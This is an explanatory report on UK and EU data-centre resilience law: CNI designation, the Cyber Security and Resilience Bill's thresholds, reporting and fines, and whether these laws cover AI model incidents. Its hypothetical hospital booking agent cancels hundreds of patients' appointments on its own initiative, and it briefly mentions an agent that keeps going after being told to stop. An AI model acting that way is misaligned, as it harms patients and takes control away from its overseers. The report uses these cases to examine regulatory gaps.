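# Critical-infrastructure and cyber-resilience law for data centres, and whether it can cover AI incidents

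## What separates a data-centre outage, a breach and an AI model incident?

A data centre is a building that houses computers and keeps them powered, cooled and guarded. Nearly all digital activity, from email and hospital records to the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models, runs in these buildings. In September 2024 the UK government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure (CNI), its label for facilities whose loss would seriously harm essential services, national security or the working of the state. Parliament is debating a bill that would require their operators to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The European Union already regulates data centres through two 2022 directives. NIS2 covers cyber security, and the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive covers physical and other non-cyber threats.

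The drafters of these laws had outages and breaches in mind. In an outage, a service stops because something it depends on has failed. In a breach, somebody gets into a system or its data without permission. An AI model incident is harm or near-harm that arises from what a model does or can do, even if no computer has failed and no intruder has got in. How far existing laws cover such an incident depends partly on which company runs which part of an AI service.

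### The layers of an AI service

A hospital might use an AI assistant to manage outpatient bookings. Staff use an application built by a software company or the hospital's own IT department, which determines what the assistant can see and do, such as read the calendar, move an appointment or send a letter. The application passes each request to a model, the trained system that interprets the request and works out a response. An AI developer trained that model and decided how to release it. The model runs on computing power that a cloud provider rents out over the internet, so the developer need not own any machines. The cloud service uses racks of servers with chips suited to AI work, housed in a building where a data-centre operator supplies the electricity, the cooling and the locks on the doors.

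The UK government's factsheet on the bill, *Data centres* (last updated in March 2026), places a "data centre service" entirely at the bottom of this stack. The definition covers a structure with a hall for housing, connecting and operating IT equipment, along with the supporting electricity supply, environmental controls, security and resilience systems, but not what the equipment computes.

One company may operate at several layers. Google, for example, builds data centres, sells cloud computing and trains its own Gemini models. In other cases each layer belongs to a different firm, and the hospital may have a contract only with the firm at the top. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2025), notes that major technology companies build their own data centres and also buy space in other firms' buildings.

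Responsibility for keeping a data centre running depends on who owns the building and the computers, so it varies with the kind of site. The most common arrangement among new UK data centres is colocation. An operator such as Equinix, Digital Realty or Kao Data builds the site and rents out space to customers, who bring their own computers. The operator is responsible for physical security and the power supply, while each customer has to protect its own equipment against cyber attack. In a variant called co-hosting, the operator also owns the computers and sells storage and processing on them.

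Cloud sites are mostly "hyperscale" data centres, which can cover hundreds of thousands of square metres and draw more than 100 megawatts. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the main builders. An enterprise, or in-house, data centre has a single organisation that runs it for its own use and carries all the responsibility. Clark and colleagues report that the resilience of enterprise sites is largely unknown, and that the trade body techUK finds the anecdotal evidence, particularly from the public sector, "not encouraging".

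An AI data centre houses, powers and cools the specialised equipment used to train large models. Some serve a single AI developer, which may own the building, lease all of it from an operator, or be the only customer of a cloud provider that leases all of it. Training does not require fast responses to distant users, so these sites can be built where electricity is plentiful. The types of data centre overlap, and a colocation site may well be hyperscale in size and full of AI chips.

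Many organisations use more than one type of data centre. In a 2024 government survey cited by Clark and colleagues, 68% of large UK businesses used their own server room or data centre, 31% rented server space in someone else's, and 48% used a public cloud. Nobody has an exact count of UK data centres, because operators have not had to register with a regulator, but techUK estimated 450 in 2024. A new edition of *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) puts UK capacity at about 2 gigawatts, and the government thinks the country will need about 6 gigawatts by 2030. Ten operators take 80% of the industry's revenue, according to UK government figures.

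### How cyber-resilience law works

British and EU law in this field both derive from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the NIS Directive after the "network and information systems" it protects. Its purpose was to raise security across the EU so that the single market would work better, according to the European Parliament's *High common level of network and information security across the Union* (2016). The UK, then a member state, implemented the directive through *The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2018), in force from 10 May 2018. After Brexit, the EU replaced the directive with NIS2 (European Union, 2022), published in December 2022, but the UK had no obligation to follow and kept the 2018 Regulations. In *Data Centres*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Feryal Clark (2025)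 described them as the country's only cross-sector law specific to cyber security and said they urgently needed an update. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill ("the Bill") is that update. Ministers introduced it in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025), and by October 2026 it had reached the Lords.

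Laws of this kind all start from a list of sectors. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, a factsheet of June 2026, lists those currently covered in Britain as energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, plus three digital services: online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. The Bill would add data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances. It would also let regulators designate individual suppliers as critical. NIS2 is broader, covering 18 sectors. *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, by the law firm Travers Smith, points out that the Bill leaves out food and manufacturing, which the EU covers, even though a cyber attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion.

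A business outside the list has no duties under the regime, whatever damage its failure might do. Training AI models is not a listed activity. An AI developer that also sells cloud computing can have duties, but they apply to the cloud service.

Size thresholds usually exempt smaller firms within a listed sector. The European Union's 2016 directive exempted micro and small enterprises, which in practice means firms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million, from its chapter on digital service providers. For data centres, the Bill would instead base the threshold on electrical capacity, starting at 1 megawatt for most sites.

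Organisations above the threshold have two main duties, to manage risk and to report incidents. To manage risk, they must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to secure the systems on which their service relies. A regulator applies this standard case by case, and Part 3 of the 2018 Regulations, *Operators of essential services*, ties it to the "state of the art", so the standard rises as security practice improves. Under the same Part, an operator of an essential service must notify its regulator of "any incident which has a significant impact on the continuity" of that service, currently within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The Bill would require a first notice within 24 hours.

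Regulators then supervise and punish. Britain has twelve of them under the 2018 Regulations, on the theory that a water company and a search engine face different dangers and need supervisors with different expertise. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise data centres. The largest fine under the Bill would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

### Three kinds of incident

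During a heatwave in July 2022, two data centres serving a National Health Service (NHS) trust failed. Most clinical IT systems went down at three hospitals, and the trust spent an unplanned £1.4 million on technology. This was an outage that involved no attack. Outages are fairly common. In a 2023 worldwide survey by the Uptime Institute, an industry think tank, 60% of data-centre providers reported at least one in the previous three years, though only about 14% of those outages were serious or severe.

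An outage can fall under the 2018 Regulations even if no one attacked the system. British officials describe the approach as "all-hazards", meaning that power cuts, equipment failure and human error count alongside malware if they affect the systems behind a regulated service. In *What is NIS?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which supervises digital services, gives the example of a maintenance worker who accidentally disconnects the power to a server. If the information on the server becomes unavailable, that is still an incident, "even though no cyber-attack caused it".

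A breach begins with an intruder. In June 2024 criminals attacked a company that supplied pathology services to the NHS. The UK government attributes more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures to the attack, which also contributed to the death of a patient. That breach led to an outage, but intruders may also spend weeks inside a hospital's network before they lock anyone out, and every service works during that time. Present British law does not require the hospital to report such an intrusion, because nothing has yet been disrupted. The existing threshold therefore misses some of the incidents Parliament designed it to catch. The Bill would extend the reporting duty to incidents that could have a significant impact.

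In an invented example of an AI model incident, the hospital's booking assistant is an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools. The hospital tells the agent to reduce the number of empty appointment slots. The agent infers that patients who have missed appointments before are likely to do so again, so it cancels several hundred of their bookings and offers the slots to other people, although nobody asked it to. It uses the account the hospital gave it and does only what that account permits. The servers keep running and no passwords are compromised, but patients still lose care, much as they did in June 2024.

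The European Union defined a legal "incident" in 2016 as an event with "an actual adverse effect on the security of network and information systems", and the 2018 Regulations use the same wording. Security here means the ability of systems to resist actions that compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of the services that depend on it. In this case, the booking system was available throughout. The cancellations came from the account they appeared to come from, so authenticity was intact, and no patient's details reached an outsider.

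Whether integrity was compromised is harder to decide. A regulator could argue that unwanted changes corrupted the hospital's records. The hospital could reply that the calendar is accurate because an authorised account really did cancel the bookings it shows as cancelled. The hospital probably has the stronger argument, since the definition covers the condition of data and systems, not the quality of the decisions people or programs make with them. But the point is arguable, and the regulator would have a much easier case if the agent had deleted records outright.

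Other AI model incidents are even harder to classify as a breach or an outage. For example, a chatbot may give a user working instructions for making a dangerous chemical, or a developer may find during testing that an agent carries on after being ordered to stop. Neither case alters data or disrupts a service, but a government would want to know about both.

These laws can still cover incidents that AI causes. If an agent wipes a hospital's database, the hospital has an outage, and if one breaks into another company's network, that company has suffered a breach. Under the all-hazards approach, it doesn't matter whether a burglar, a heatwave or software caused the harm, as long as the harm is serious enough and occurs in a regulated organisation's systems. The laws are harder to apply to harm that occurs elsewhere, such as when a patient's treatment suffers or a stranger learns to make something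 dangerous, and to warnings that come before any harm.

The three also differ in how easily they are detected. A reporting deadline that runs from the moment of awareness works tolerably well for outages, which customers notice at once. It works less well when an intruder is hidden, or when an AI agent misuses its legitimate access in a way that may look like ordinary business. In joint guidance summarised in Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, cyber agencies in the UK, the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand warned that with AI agents it may be harder to identify and explain when and how something went wrong. On 20 August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that agents can carry out unintended or unsanctioned activity, and said organisations should limit agents' access, monitor them and keep the ability to shut them down, as MLex reported in *Growing agentic AI risks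 prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). This advice does not require anyone to report incidents.

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Kanishka Narayan (2026) said the government was looking at how to strengthen the Bill's regime against "AI cyber and loss of control risks", including ways to identify and report near misses. Loss of control means that an operator can no longer adequately monitor or direct an AI agent. This raises the question of whether duties written for outages and breaches can be extended to AI model incidents and, if so, which company should carry them. The data-centre operator is about to get a regulator and a duty to report, but its service ends at the data hall. The AI developer knows the model best, but the 2018 Regulations give it no duties for that model.

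## What did the UK change by naming data centres critical national infrastructure?

On 12 September 2024 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced that the government had classed the country's data centres as critical national infrastructure. It was the first new designation since space and defence were added in 2015, according to the government's press release, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*. Chris Bryant, the minister for data protection and telecoms, explained the decision the same day in a written statement to Parliament, *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure*.

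Bryant argued that essential services depend on data centres and will depend on them more as AI increases the demand for computing. The data inside attracts cyber and physical attacks, and floods and heatwaves can put a site out of action. Kyle added the example of the CrowdStrike failure that summer, which affected 60% of GP practices. The example fits poorly, because the cause was a faulty update to security software and no data centre had failed. Ministers also wanted investment. In the same announcement, Kyle welcomed a £3.75 billion proposal for Europe's largest data centre, in Hertfordshire, and presented CNI status as a reassurance to companies thinking of building in Britain.

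### What counts as critical

The UK sorts its critical infrastructure into 13 sectors, including energy, water, health, finance and food. Instead of creating a fourteenth sector for data infrastructure, Bryant added it to the communications sector, which already had sub-sectors for broadcasting, post, and internet and telecoms. "Data infrastructure" means both the physical data centres and the cloud services that run in them. The press release lists Microsoft, Amazon and Google as examples of the cloud companies included.

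*Protecting and enhancing the security and resilience of UK data infrastructure* (2023), a consultation paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives the official definition of critical national infrastructure (CNI). CNI consists of the "critical elements of infrastructure", which can be assets, facilities, systems, networks or processes, together with the workers who run them. An element is critical if its loss or compromise could have a major detrimental impact on the availability, integrity or delivery of essential services, taking account of significant economic or social effects. It is also critical if losing or compromising it could seriously affect the country's security or defence, or the state's ability to function.

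The definition depends on the consequences of a failure, regardless of how likely it is or whether a flood or a foreign government would cause it. Because the definition includes integrity, it also covers services that keep running but can no longer be trusted, and it refers specifically to those whose corruption could cause many deaths. An example would be a laboratory system that returned the wrong blood groups.

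The definition, read literally, covers only the most important sites, and in 2023 DSIT expected "some parts of the data centre sector" to meet it. The government had previously designated individual data centres case by case. The Record's *UK designates the data center sector part of its 'Critical National Infrastructure'* gives sites that handle government or defence data as examples. The 2024 decision applied to the whole sector. Neither Bryant's statement nor the press release sets a minimum size or lists any sites.

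The whole sector has CNI status, but officials probably don't treat every data centre alike. In each CNI sector, a lead department (DSIT for data centres) works with companies to identify which assets are critical. The government records those assets in a secure database, where officials with security clearance can look for dependencies between them. The attention a site receives therefore depends on a judgement that outsiders cannot see.

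### What operators gained

In the press release, the government promised a dedicated team of senior officials to monitor and anticipate threats to data infrastructure. Operators would get priority access to the security agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, and the team would co-ordinate access to the emergency services during an incident. If attackers hit a data centre holding NHS patient records, for instance, the government would intervene to make sure contingency plans were in place for appointments and operations. The Cabinet Office leads the wider CNI system, through which DSIT can reach the departments responsible for energy, water and other sectors that data centres depend on.

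The most tangible benefit is protection from power cuts. Grid operators can impose planned emergency cuts if demand threatens to exceed supply, but Clark and colleagues report in the 2025 edition of their Commons Library briefing that CNI sites are exempt. The industry had wanted this exemption since the 2022 energy crisis, when the government's reasonable worst case included rolling blackouts. Telecoms networks would have kept their electricity under those plans but data centres would not, so the networks might have stayed on while the computers behind them shut down.

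Other promised benefits are less clear. The government said that CNI status would deter cyber criminals, but did not reply when The Record asked how. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, quoted by Clark and colleagues, called the claim that designation would protect data centres from cyber attacks "somewhat optimistic". Industry representatives welcomed the decision, but those who spoke to The Record saw it more as a statement of intent than a change with immediate effects.

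### What operators did not have to do

The designation created no legal duty, no obligation to report incidents and no penalty. Clark and colleagues state that it "does not, in itself, introduce any new requirements on data centres". Ministers have confirmed this while arguing for the Bill. DSIT wrote in its impact assessment, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), that data centres were "currently not regulated directly", unlike other CNI utilities. In March 2026, eighteen months after the designation, the government wrote in a factsheet that there were still "no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience".

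Critical national infrastructure (CNI) is an administrative category, and ministers can add to it without passing a law. Companies in other CNI sectors have duties because separate legislation imposes them. For example, an electricity company must report serious incidents because the 2018 Regulations list energy, and it would have to do so even if energy were not CNI. The same Regulations cover online marketplaces, which are not in any of the 13 CNI sectors.

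Some data centres are subject to legal rules that predate the 2024 designation and don't depend on it. When a water company or a telecoms firm runs its own data centre, the security rules for its sector extend to that site. Cloud providers come under the 2018 Regulations, and data protection law requires whoever is responsible for personal data to keep it secure. Kanishka Narayan, a DSIT minister, pointed out in a written answer that ministers can also intervene in some acquisitions under the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres*, 2026).

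In 2023, DSIT told the industry to expect "enhanced levels of support and scrutiny" if designation went ahead. But no statute backs the designation, so scrutiny relies on co-operation. An operator could legally refuse to answer the new team's questions, and ministers could not order it to fix a weakness. DSIT's *Cyber security and resilience policy statement* (2025) acknowledged that the government could not direct even organisations already regulated under the 2018 Regulations to deal with a cyber threat, including when it judged this essential to national security.

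### From the 2023 consultation to the Bill

The plan to regulate data centres is older than the designation. On 14 December 2023 the previous, Conservative government opened a ten-week consultation on the sector's security and resilience. This followed a call for views in 2022 and voluntary audits of a sample of data centres, where government security specialists found generally high standards but also gaps and inconsistencies between sites.

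DSIT argued that the market would not close those gaps. A colocation operator tends to provide the protection its customers ask for, and each customer thinks about its own losses, so nobody pays to prevent the wider damage if hundreds of customers fail together. An operator may also see little reason to spend money preparing for an extreme event if it treats the event as *force majeure*, which excuses it from liability under its contracts. A serious failure could therefore harm the country far more than it harms the operator.

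The evidence for this was thin, and DSIT admitted that its data was not always available or representative. It blamed the lack of any reporting duty and relied on the precautionary principle, under which government should treat a risk as likely enough to act on if the damage could be catastrophic and the probability is unknown. techUK was less worried. In its response, cited by Clark and colleagues, it said that a failed piece of equipment very rarely takes down a whole site, and that a well-designed service runs from several sites and can survive the loss of one. That is a fair description of good practice, but it doesn't show how many operators and customers follow it. By November 2024 techUK itself acknowledged that standards on climate risk varied significantly, and that for some operators adopting them looked like "a routine formality".

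The consultation treated CNI designation separately from regulation, discussing it in a chapter on voluntary measures and industry support. In the chapters on a new legal framework, DSIT proposed that operators register with a regulator, meet baseline security standards, submit to testing and report significant incidents. These duties would have applied to "third-party" data centres, which sell space or hosting to other organisations. Nine months before a different government designated these sites as CNI, the department had already concluded that they needed statutory oversight.

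That government, elected in July 2024, announced the Bill in its first King's Speech, but the plan did not include data centres. DSIT added them in April 2025, among additional measures it was considering. It said it would introduce proportionate oversight "in recognition of" their new CNI status. After reading the consultation responses, it had also widened the proposal to cover data centres regardless of what services they offered or who owned them, including large sites that companies run for themselves. The Bill introduced that November included data centres.

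DSIT estimated in 2023 that about 170 operators ran at least 250 colocation sites in the UK, but research it commissioned in 2024 found 68 operators and 224 sites. The two counts may define an operator differently, but a gap that wide is an argument for compulsory registration.

The designation's role was political. It gave ministers a simple case for legislating, which was that data centres had the same status as water and energy but none of the same rules. The law firm Pinsent Masons said in September 2024 that regulation "may be on the horizon", even though the designation did not appear to bring any. The policy work came from elsewhere. In committee in February 2026, a minister told MPs that the previous government's assessment of the threats had informed the decision to include data centres (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third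 sitting) Debate*, 2026). Because the Bill's threshold is electrical capacity, an operator would not escape its duties by arguing that its site was not critical. The Bill has not become law, so the 23 November 2026 edition by Clark and colleagues still has a section on the government's "proposals for reform" of data-centre resilience.

### Planning permission

Some lawyers think CNI status helps developers get data centres built. Travers Smith's *Planning Data Centres in the UK* argues that the framing matters when a project meets opposition, because decision-makers must weigh local concerns against clear statements of national need. But the statements that carry most weight are in planning policy. Clark and colleagues report that English councils must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres, and that developers can opt to have the Secretary of State decide an application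 instead of the council. The government was already consulting on the first change in July 2024, before the designation. A minister cited CNI status as background to the second in a November 2025 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2025), but that change required separate regulations. An applicant can use the label as evidence of need, and it may sway a close decision, but it does not guarantee approval. Local opposition has also grown since 2024.

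### The AI inside the building

In his statement, Bryant mentioned AI only as a reason why Britain will need more data centres. He designated buildings and cloud infrastructure, but not models or the companies that train them. In October 2025 an MP asked whether OpenAI's UK data storage facilities would face routine government security audits. Narayan mentioned the designation in his reply, published in Parallel Parliament's *OpenAI: Data Centres* (2025), but did not claim that it allowed any audit. He said the Bill would cover OpenAI's operations where they used colocation services that it regulated. He also cited procurement rules that require companies holding official government data to have a basic cyber-security certificate. Those rules are conditions of selling to the government and apply whether or not a data centre is critical.

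If an AI agent cancelled hundreds of hospital appointments, as in the earlier example, DSIT's team would know whom to call at the data centre, which would help in an emergency. But CNI status would not let ministers demand the agent's logs from the operator, the cloud provider or the developer, or order any of them to shut the agent down. For that, ministers would need another law or the company's cooperation.

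Designating the AI itself as CNI would not help much. The definition of CNI includes "systems", so a model the health service relied on could qualify in principle, but its developer would get support from officials and, as with data centres, no new duties. The test also concerns the consequences of a system being lost or compromised, whereas the hospital's agent did its damage while it was working and under the hospital's own account. The 2024 decision directly affects the machines in data centres only through the exemption from emergency power cuts, which keeps them running whatever they are being used for.

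## What would the UK Bill require of data-centre operators?

The Bill would add "data infrastructure" to the list of sectors in the 2018 Regulations. A data-centre operator above a size threshold would become an "operator of an essential service", the legal category that already includes electricity and water companies. It would have to register, protect its systems, report serious incidents and near misses, and warn customers likely to be harmed by an incident. These duties do not bind anyone yet, because the two Houses of Parliament have not yet agreed the final text. Quotations and clause numbers here follow the version DSIT introduced in November 2025, and later amendments may have changed some of them.

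### Which data centres come within the Bill

Clause 4 defines a data-centre service by its physical structure, which can be a building, part of a building or a group of buildings. An operator running one floor of a shared block can therefore be providing a data-centre service, and one with four small halls on the same campus probably could not stay under the threshold by counting each hall separately.

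The threshold depends on "rated IT load", which is "the maximum electrical power available for the operation of relevant IT equipment". Power for cooling and lighting does not count. The Bill covers a site that serves other organisations if its rated IT load is at least 1 megawatt. If each rack of servers drew 10 kilowatts, 1 megawatt would supply 100 racks.

The government's *Data centres* factsheet (version of 6 March 2026) has the same figures but describes rated IT load as the power supplied to installed equipment during normal operation. The difference matters for a half-empty building. Suppose an operator opens a hall with 3 megawatts available, but its customers' machines draw only 600 kilowatts in the first year. Under the factsheet's description, the hall might be too small to regulate. Under the Bill's wording, which a court would apply, it is three times the minimum size.

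For a company's own in-house ("enterprise") site, the threshold is 10 megawatts. A site counts as enterprise only if its "sole purpose" is to provide IT for the business of whoever owns or manages it. A bank with a 4-megawatt data centre for its own systems would have no data-centre duties. If it rented out a few spare racks to another firm, the site would lose its enterprise status and the 1-megawatt threshold would apply. The distinction will seldom matter to companies that train large AI models. Clark and colleagues describe the government's AI Growth Zones as places that can support data centres of over 500 megawatts, well above both thresholds.

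Electrical capacity is easy to check, but it is only a rough guide to a site's importance. A half-megawatt site could run the prescription system for a whole region. In August 2026 Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, proposed letting Ofcom regulate a data centre of any size if an incident there would be likely to significantly affect the economy or daily life (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). The 2018 Regulations already let a regulator designate an individual operator below the threshold, but that power depends on the likely disruption to the essential service itself, rather than the wider effects her amendment would have covered.

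The Bill would apply to foreign operators too. An American company with a site in Slough would have the same duties as a British one, and would also have to nominate someone in the UK to act for it. The Bill also covers government data centres, except those of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. It exempts commercial services for government "to the extent that" they exist to handle secret or top secret material, so a colocation operator with one locked hall for such material would still have duties for the rest of the building.

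### Who would regulate them

Clause 4 makes Ofcom and the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, "acting jointly", the regulator for data centres. In the March factsheet, the government calls Ofcom the "operational regulator". Operators would register with Ofcom and report incidents to it, and its staff would carry out inspections. DSIT and Ofcom would work with the industry on the technical detail of the rules.

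The ministerial side of this arrangement has since changed. Departments were unsettled after a reorganisation in July 2026, and Hansard's *Digital Government (Disclosure of Information) Regulations 2026* (2026) records Baroness Lloyd of Effra speaking on 2 September as a minister in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The title in the Bill may need correcting. This should make little difference to operators, because ministers can transfer functions between departments by order and Ofcom would still do the day-to-day work.

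Cloud providers answer to a different regulator, the Information Commission, the successor to the ICO. A company that runs a data centre and sells cloud computing from it would have duties as both, so it could have to report a single fire to two regulators. The Bill avoids another overlap by not classing a company as a "managed service provider", its term for firms that look after other organisations' IT, just because it runs a data centre.

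### Registration and security measures

The law would automatically treat an operator as designated from the first day it met the threshold. The operator would then have three months to send the regulator the details listed in clause 13, which are its name, its registered or principal office, the names of its directors or partners, and its contact details. It would have to report any change within seven days.

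This short list omits the data centres' addresses, capacity, customers and type of computing, even though the government has had trouble counting the sector. Ofcom could request such information by formal notice, and ministers could add categories through secondary legislation, the detailed rules they make under an Act. But an operator that gave only the information now listed could comply without revealing that it had just opened one of the largest AI sites in Europe.

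Once data centres joined the list, the existing duty to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures would apply to their operators. The duty covers the systems that the operator's service relies on. In a colocation site, these would include the software that controls the chillers, switches the power between the grid and the generators, and unlocks the doors. They would not normally include a customer's servers, because the operator does not need them to provide space, power and cooling.

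The operator must also prevent incidents and limit their impact, to keep the service running. Compliance therefore includes spare cooling and backup power as well as firewalls and passwords. The Bill does not specify how many generators a site needs or how many hours of fuel it must hold. A small site whose customers all keep a second copy of their data elsewhere could reasonably spend less than one that several hospitals depend on.

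The government plans a statutory code of practice, which Ofcom would use when assessing compliance. Ministers could also make regulations with specific requirements for managing risk, strengthening physical and cyber resilience, and responding to incidents. Until they do, each operator has to decide what is proportionate, and may not find out that Ofcom disagrees until after an inspection or a failure.

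### What an operator would have to report

Organisations have reported very few incidents under the present rules. In its explanatory notes to the Bill, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counts 13 in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021. The press covered several high-profile incidents while regulators lacked crucial details. By comparison, the National Cyber Security Centre dealt with 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to September 2025. The years differ and many of those victims were probably outside the regulated sectors, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain all of it.

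Clause 15 would broaden the definition of an incident from an event with an actual adverse effect on security to any event that harms, or could harm, the "operation or security" of network and information systems. An event capable of causing harm would count even if it caused no harm. Adding "operation" means that an event that makes a system work badly would also count, even if nobody had compromised the system's security.

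Most incidents on this definition would be trivial, so the Bill adds a second test to decide which ones an operator must report. For data centres it is wider than for anyone else. A "data centre incident" is one that "could have had, has had, is having or is likely to have" any of the following:

- a significant impact on the operation or security of the systems the operator relies on to provide its service
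- a significant impact on the continuity of that service in the UK
- any other significant impact in the UK.

Only data-centre operators would have to report near misses, in which nothing went wrong but something easily could have. Other operators of essential services, along with cloud and managed service providers, would have to report an incident only if it had affected the operation or security of their systems and its impact was significant or likely to become so.

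In the factsheet, the government defends the wider test as a way to detect risks early and to capture disruption "even when network systems aren't directly affected". The second part is not quite accurate, because a data-centre incident must still meet the Bill's definition of an "incident", so it must at least be capable of affecting a network or information system. In practice, this requirement will rarely exempt an operator from reporting, because almost anything that threatens a data centre, from a burst pipe to a strike by security guards, could affect the computers inside.

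What operators must report depends heavily on the meaning of "significant". For other essential services, the Bill lists what to consider: the extent of the disruption, the number of users, the duration, the area affected and whether anyone's data was compromised. It has no such list for data centres, and the government intends to set the factors in secondary legislation. They will matter most for near misses. Data centres carry spare equipment so that failures have no consequences, so a large operator will see many failures that would have been serious without the spare. Treating all of them as failures that "could have had" a significant impact would give Ofcom far more reports than it could use, while treating none of them that way would make the near-miss rule pointless.

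### A power failure at a 20-megawatt site

A hypothetical colocation site has a rated IT load of 20 megawatts. Its customers include a cloud provider and a company that stores X-rays for hospitals. At 2 pm on a Tuesday, the site's grid connection fails. Batteries take over at once and five diesel generators start within a minute, but a software fault prevents two of them from connecting. The batteries covering those two generators' share of the load run out after ten minutes. By 2.11 pm, about 8 megawatts of customers' equipment has shut down, and the shift manager confirms the shutdown at 2.15 pm.

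If all five generators had connected, the operator would probably have had nothing to report, because the backup would have worked as intended. If engineers had connected the last two by hand with seconds of battery life left, no customer would have noticed, but the operator would probably still have had to report the incident because it "could have had" a significant impact.

The reporting clock starts when the operator is "first aware" that a data-centre incident is happening. Here that is 2.15 pm, because losing two-fifths of the site leaves little doubt. In a less obvious case, an operator that spent three hours finding out whether a fault had affected anyone important might claim that it became aware of a reportable incident only after those three hours.

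At 3.30 pm the engineers connect the remaining generators. Customers then have to restart their own machines, and the X-ray company is not fully running again until 9 pm. The Bill sets no reporting deadline within these hours, so the operator's staff are free to deal with the failure.

By 2.15 pm on Wednesday, 24 hours after it became aware of the incident, the operator must give the regulator an initial notification in writing. It has to include only the operator's name, the data-centre service concerned and "brief details of the incident", so two or three sentences would be enough. The operator must send a copy at the same time to the National Cyber Security Centre, which is the UK's computer security incident response team.

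The full notification is due by 2.15 pm on Friday. The Bill allows 72 hours from the moment of awareness, so the operator has two days after the first deadline, not three. It must set out, so far as it knows:

- when the incident happened, how long it lasted and whether it is still going on
- the nature of the incident
- its actual, likely or possible impact, including any impact abroad
- details of any incident at another regulated organisation that caused it, and which organisation that was
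- anything else that might help the regulator.

The electricity network company may well be a regulated organisation, in which case the operator would have to describe the grid failure and name the company. By Friday the operator may know that software stopped the generators from connecting, but not why. The Bill as introduced does not require a final report once the operator finds the cause, although Ofcom could demand the information. Neither notification has to cover what the customers' computers were doing.

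After submitting the full notification, the operator must take reasonable steps to establish which of its UK customers are likely to be adversely affected, and notify them "as soon as reasonably practicable". It must consider the disruption to each customer's service, any risk to the customer's data and any other effect on the customer's systems. The notice must describe the incident and explain why the operator thinks the customer is likely to be adversely affected.

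Warning customers achieves little in a power cut, because the X-ray company knew on Tuesday afternoon that its servers were off. A warning would be more useful if an intruder had got into the software that controls the doors, since customers would have no other way of finding out. Yet the operator could wait until the third day to file its full notification, and would only have to warn customers after that. Contracts may require a faster warning, and a sensible operator would not wait. The duty also covers only the operator's own customers, so the hospitals would have to hear from the X-ray company.

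Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) adds that providers would have to keep customers informed as an incident develops. The November 2025 text requires only one notice, so this may reflect a later amendment or loose wording. The article also says data-centre operators would report to the Information Commissioner, which is wrong under clause 15. But it points out that a genuine warning can look like fraud, especially if it asks people to change their passwords. In a survey for the email company Exclaimer, 46% of 1,000 UK adults had doubted whether a message they received was genuine. Exclaimer's advice to agree a trusted channel in advance is sound, although the company has an interest in the matter and a data centre's customers are businesses rather than the general public.

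The cloud provider in the same building would have to decide separately whether the disruption to its own users was significant and, if so, report to the Information Commission on the same 24-hour and 72-hour timetable. One power failure could produce several reports to several regulators. The rule about naming the organisation where a problem started should help officials recognise that the reports describe the same event.

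Once Ofcom or the National Cyber Security Centre receives a report, it can advise the operator or warn other regulated organisations, without passing on confidential information. If the public needs to know, either body can publish details after consulting the operator, and Ofcom can order the operator to publish them. The November 2025 text also lets the National Cyber Security Centre alert its counterparts in any country where the incident is likely to have a significant impact. In October 2026 the government proposed limiting international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence partners, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

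### Fines, fees and the number of sites

Ofcom could demand information, enter and inspect premises, and interview staff. If an operator fell short, Ofcom could issue a formal notification, order interim security measures or impose a fine, including a daily fine while a breach continued. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, for more serious breaches, and £10 million or 2% for less serious ones. For more serious breaches, the 4% limit would exceed £17 million only for companies with turnover above £425 million a year. A smaller operator would face the £17 million limit, which could exceed its annual profit, though Ofcom could fine it far less.

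Operators would also pay for their own supervision. Clause 17 lets a regulator recover its costs, including what it spent preparing to charge, through regular charges that it can base on turnover. The regulator must consult before setting up a charging scheme and publish what it collects and spends. It can also bill an operator for work on that operator's case, but not for the cost of defending an appeal.

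Until operators register, the best guide to how many sites the Bill covers is the 2024 count of 224 colocation sites. The Bill would exclude any of these below 1 megawatt and add in-house sites of 10 megawatts or more. Ten operators control two-thirds of the UK's live capacity, according to the government's factsheet. Most of the capacity therefore belongs to companies that can spread the cost of compliance over many sites. The duties will be a greater burden for a firm with a single 1.5-megawatt building.

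On the benefits side, the government estimates that outages cost the industry "low single-digit billions" of pounds a year, and cost customers £0.7 billion in lost productivity in 2019. These figures do not measure how many outages the Bill would prevent, and much of the cost must come from failures that operators already have good commercial reasons to avoid.

### When the duties would start

The Bill has taken more than a year to get through Parliament. The Commons gave it a second reading on 6 January 2026 and examined it in committee in February. Parliament's page on the Bill shows that it was unfinished when the session ended and that MPs resumed work on it in the next one. They completed its third reading on 16 June. The Lords debated it from July and gave it a third reading on 2 November.

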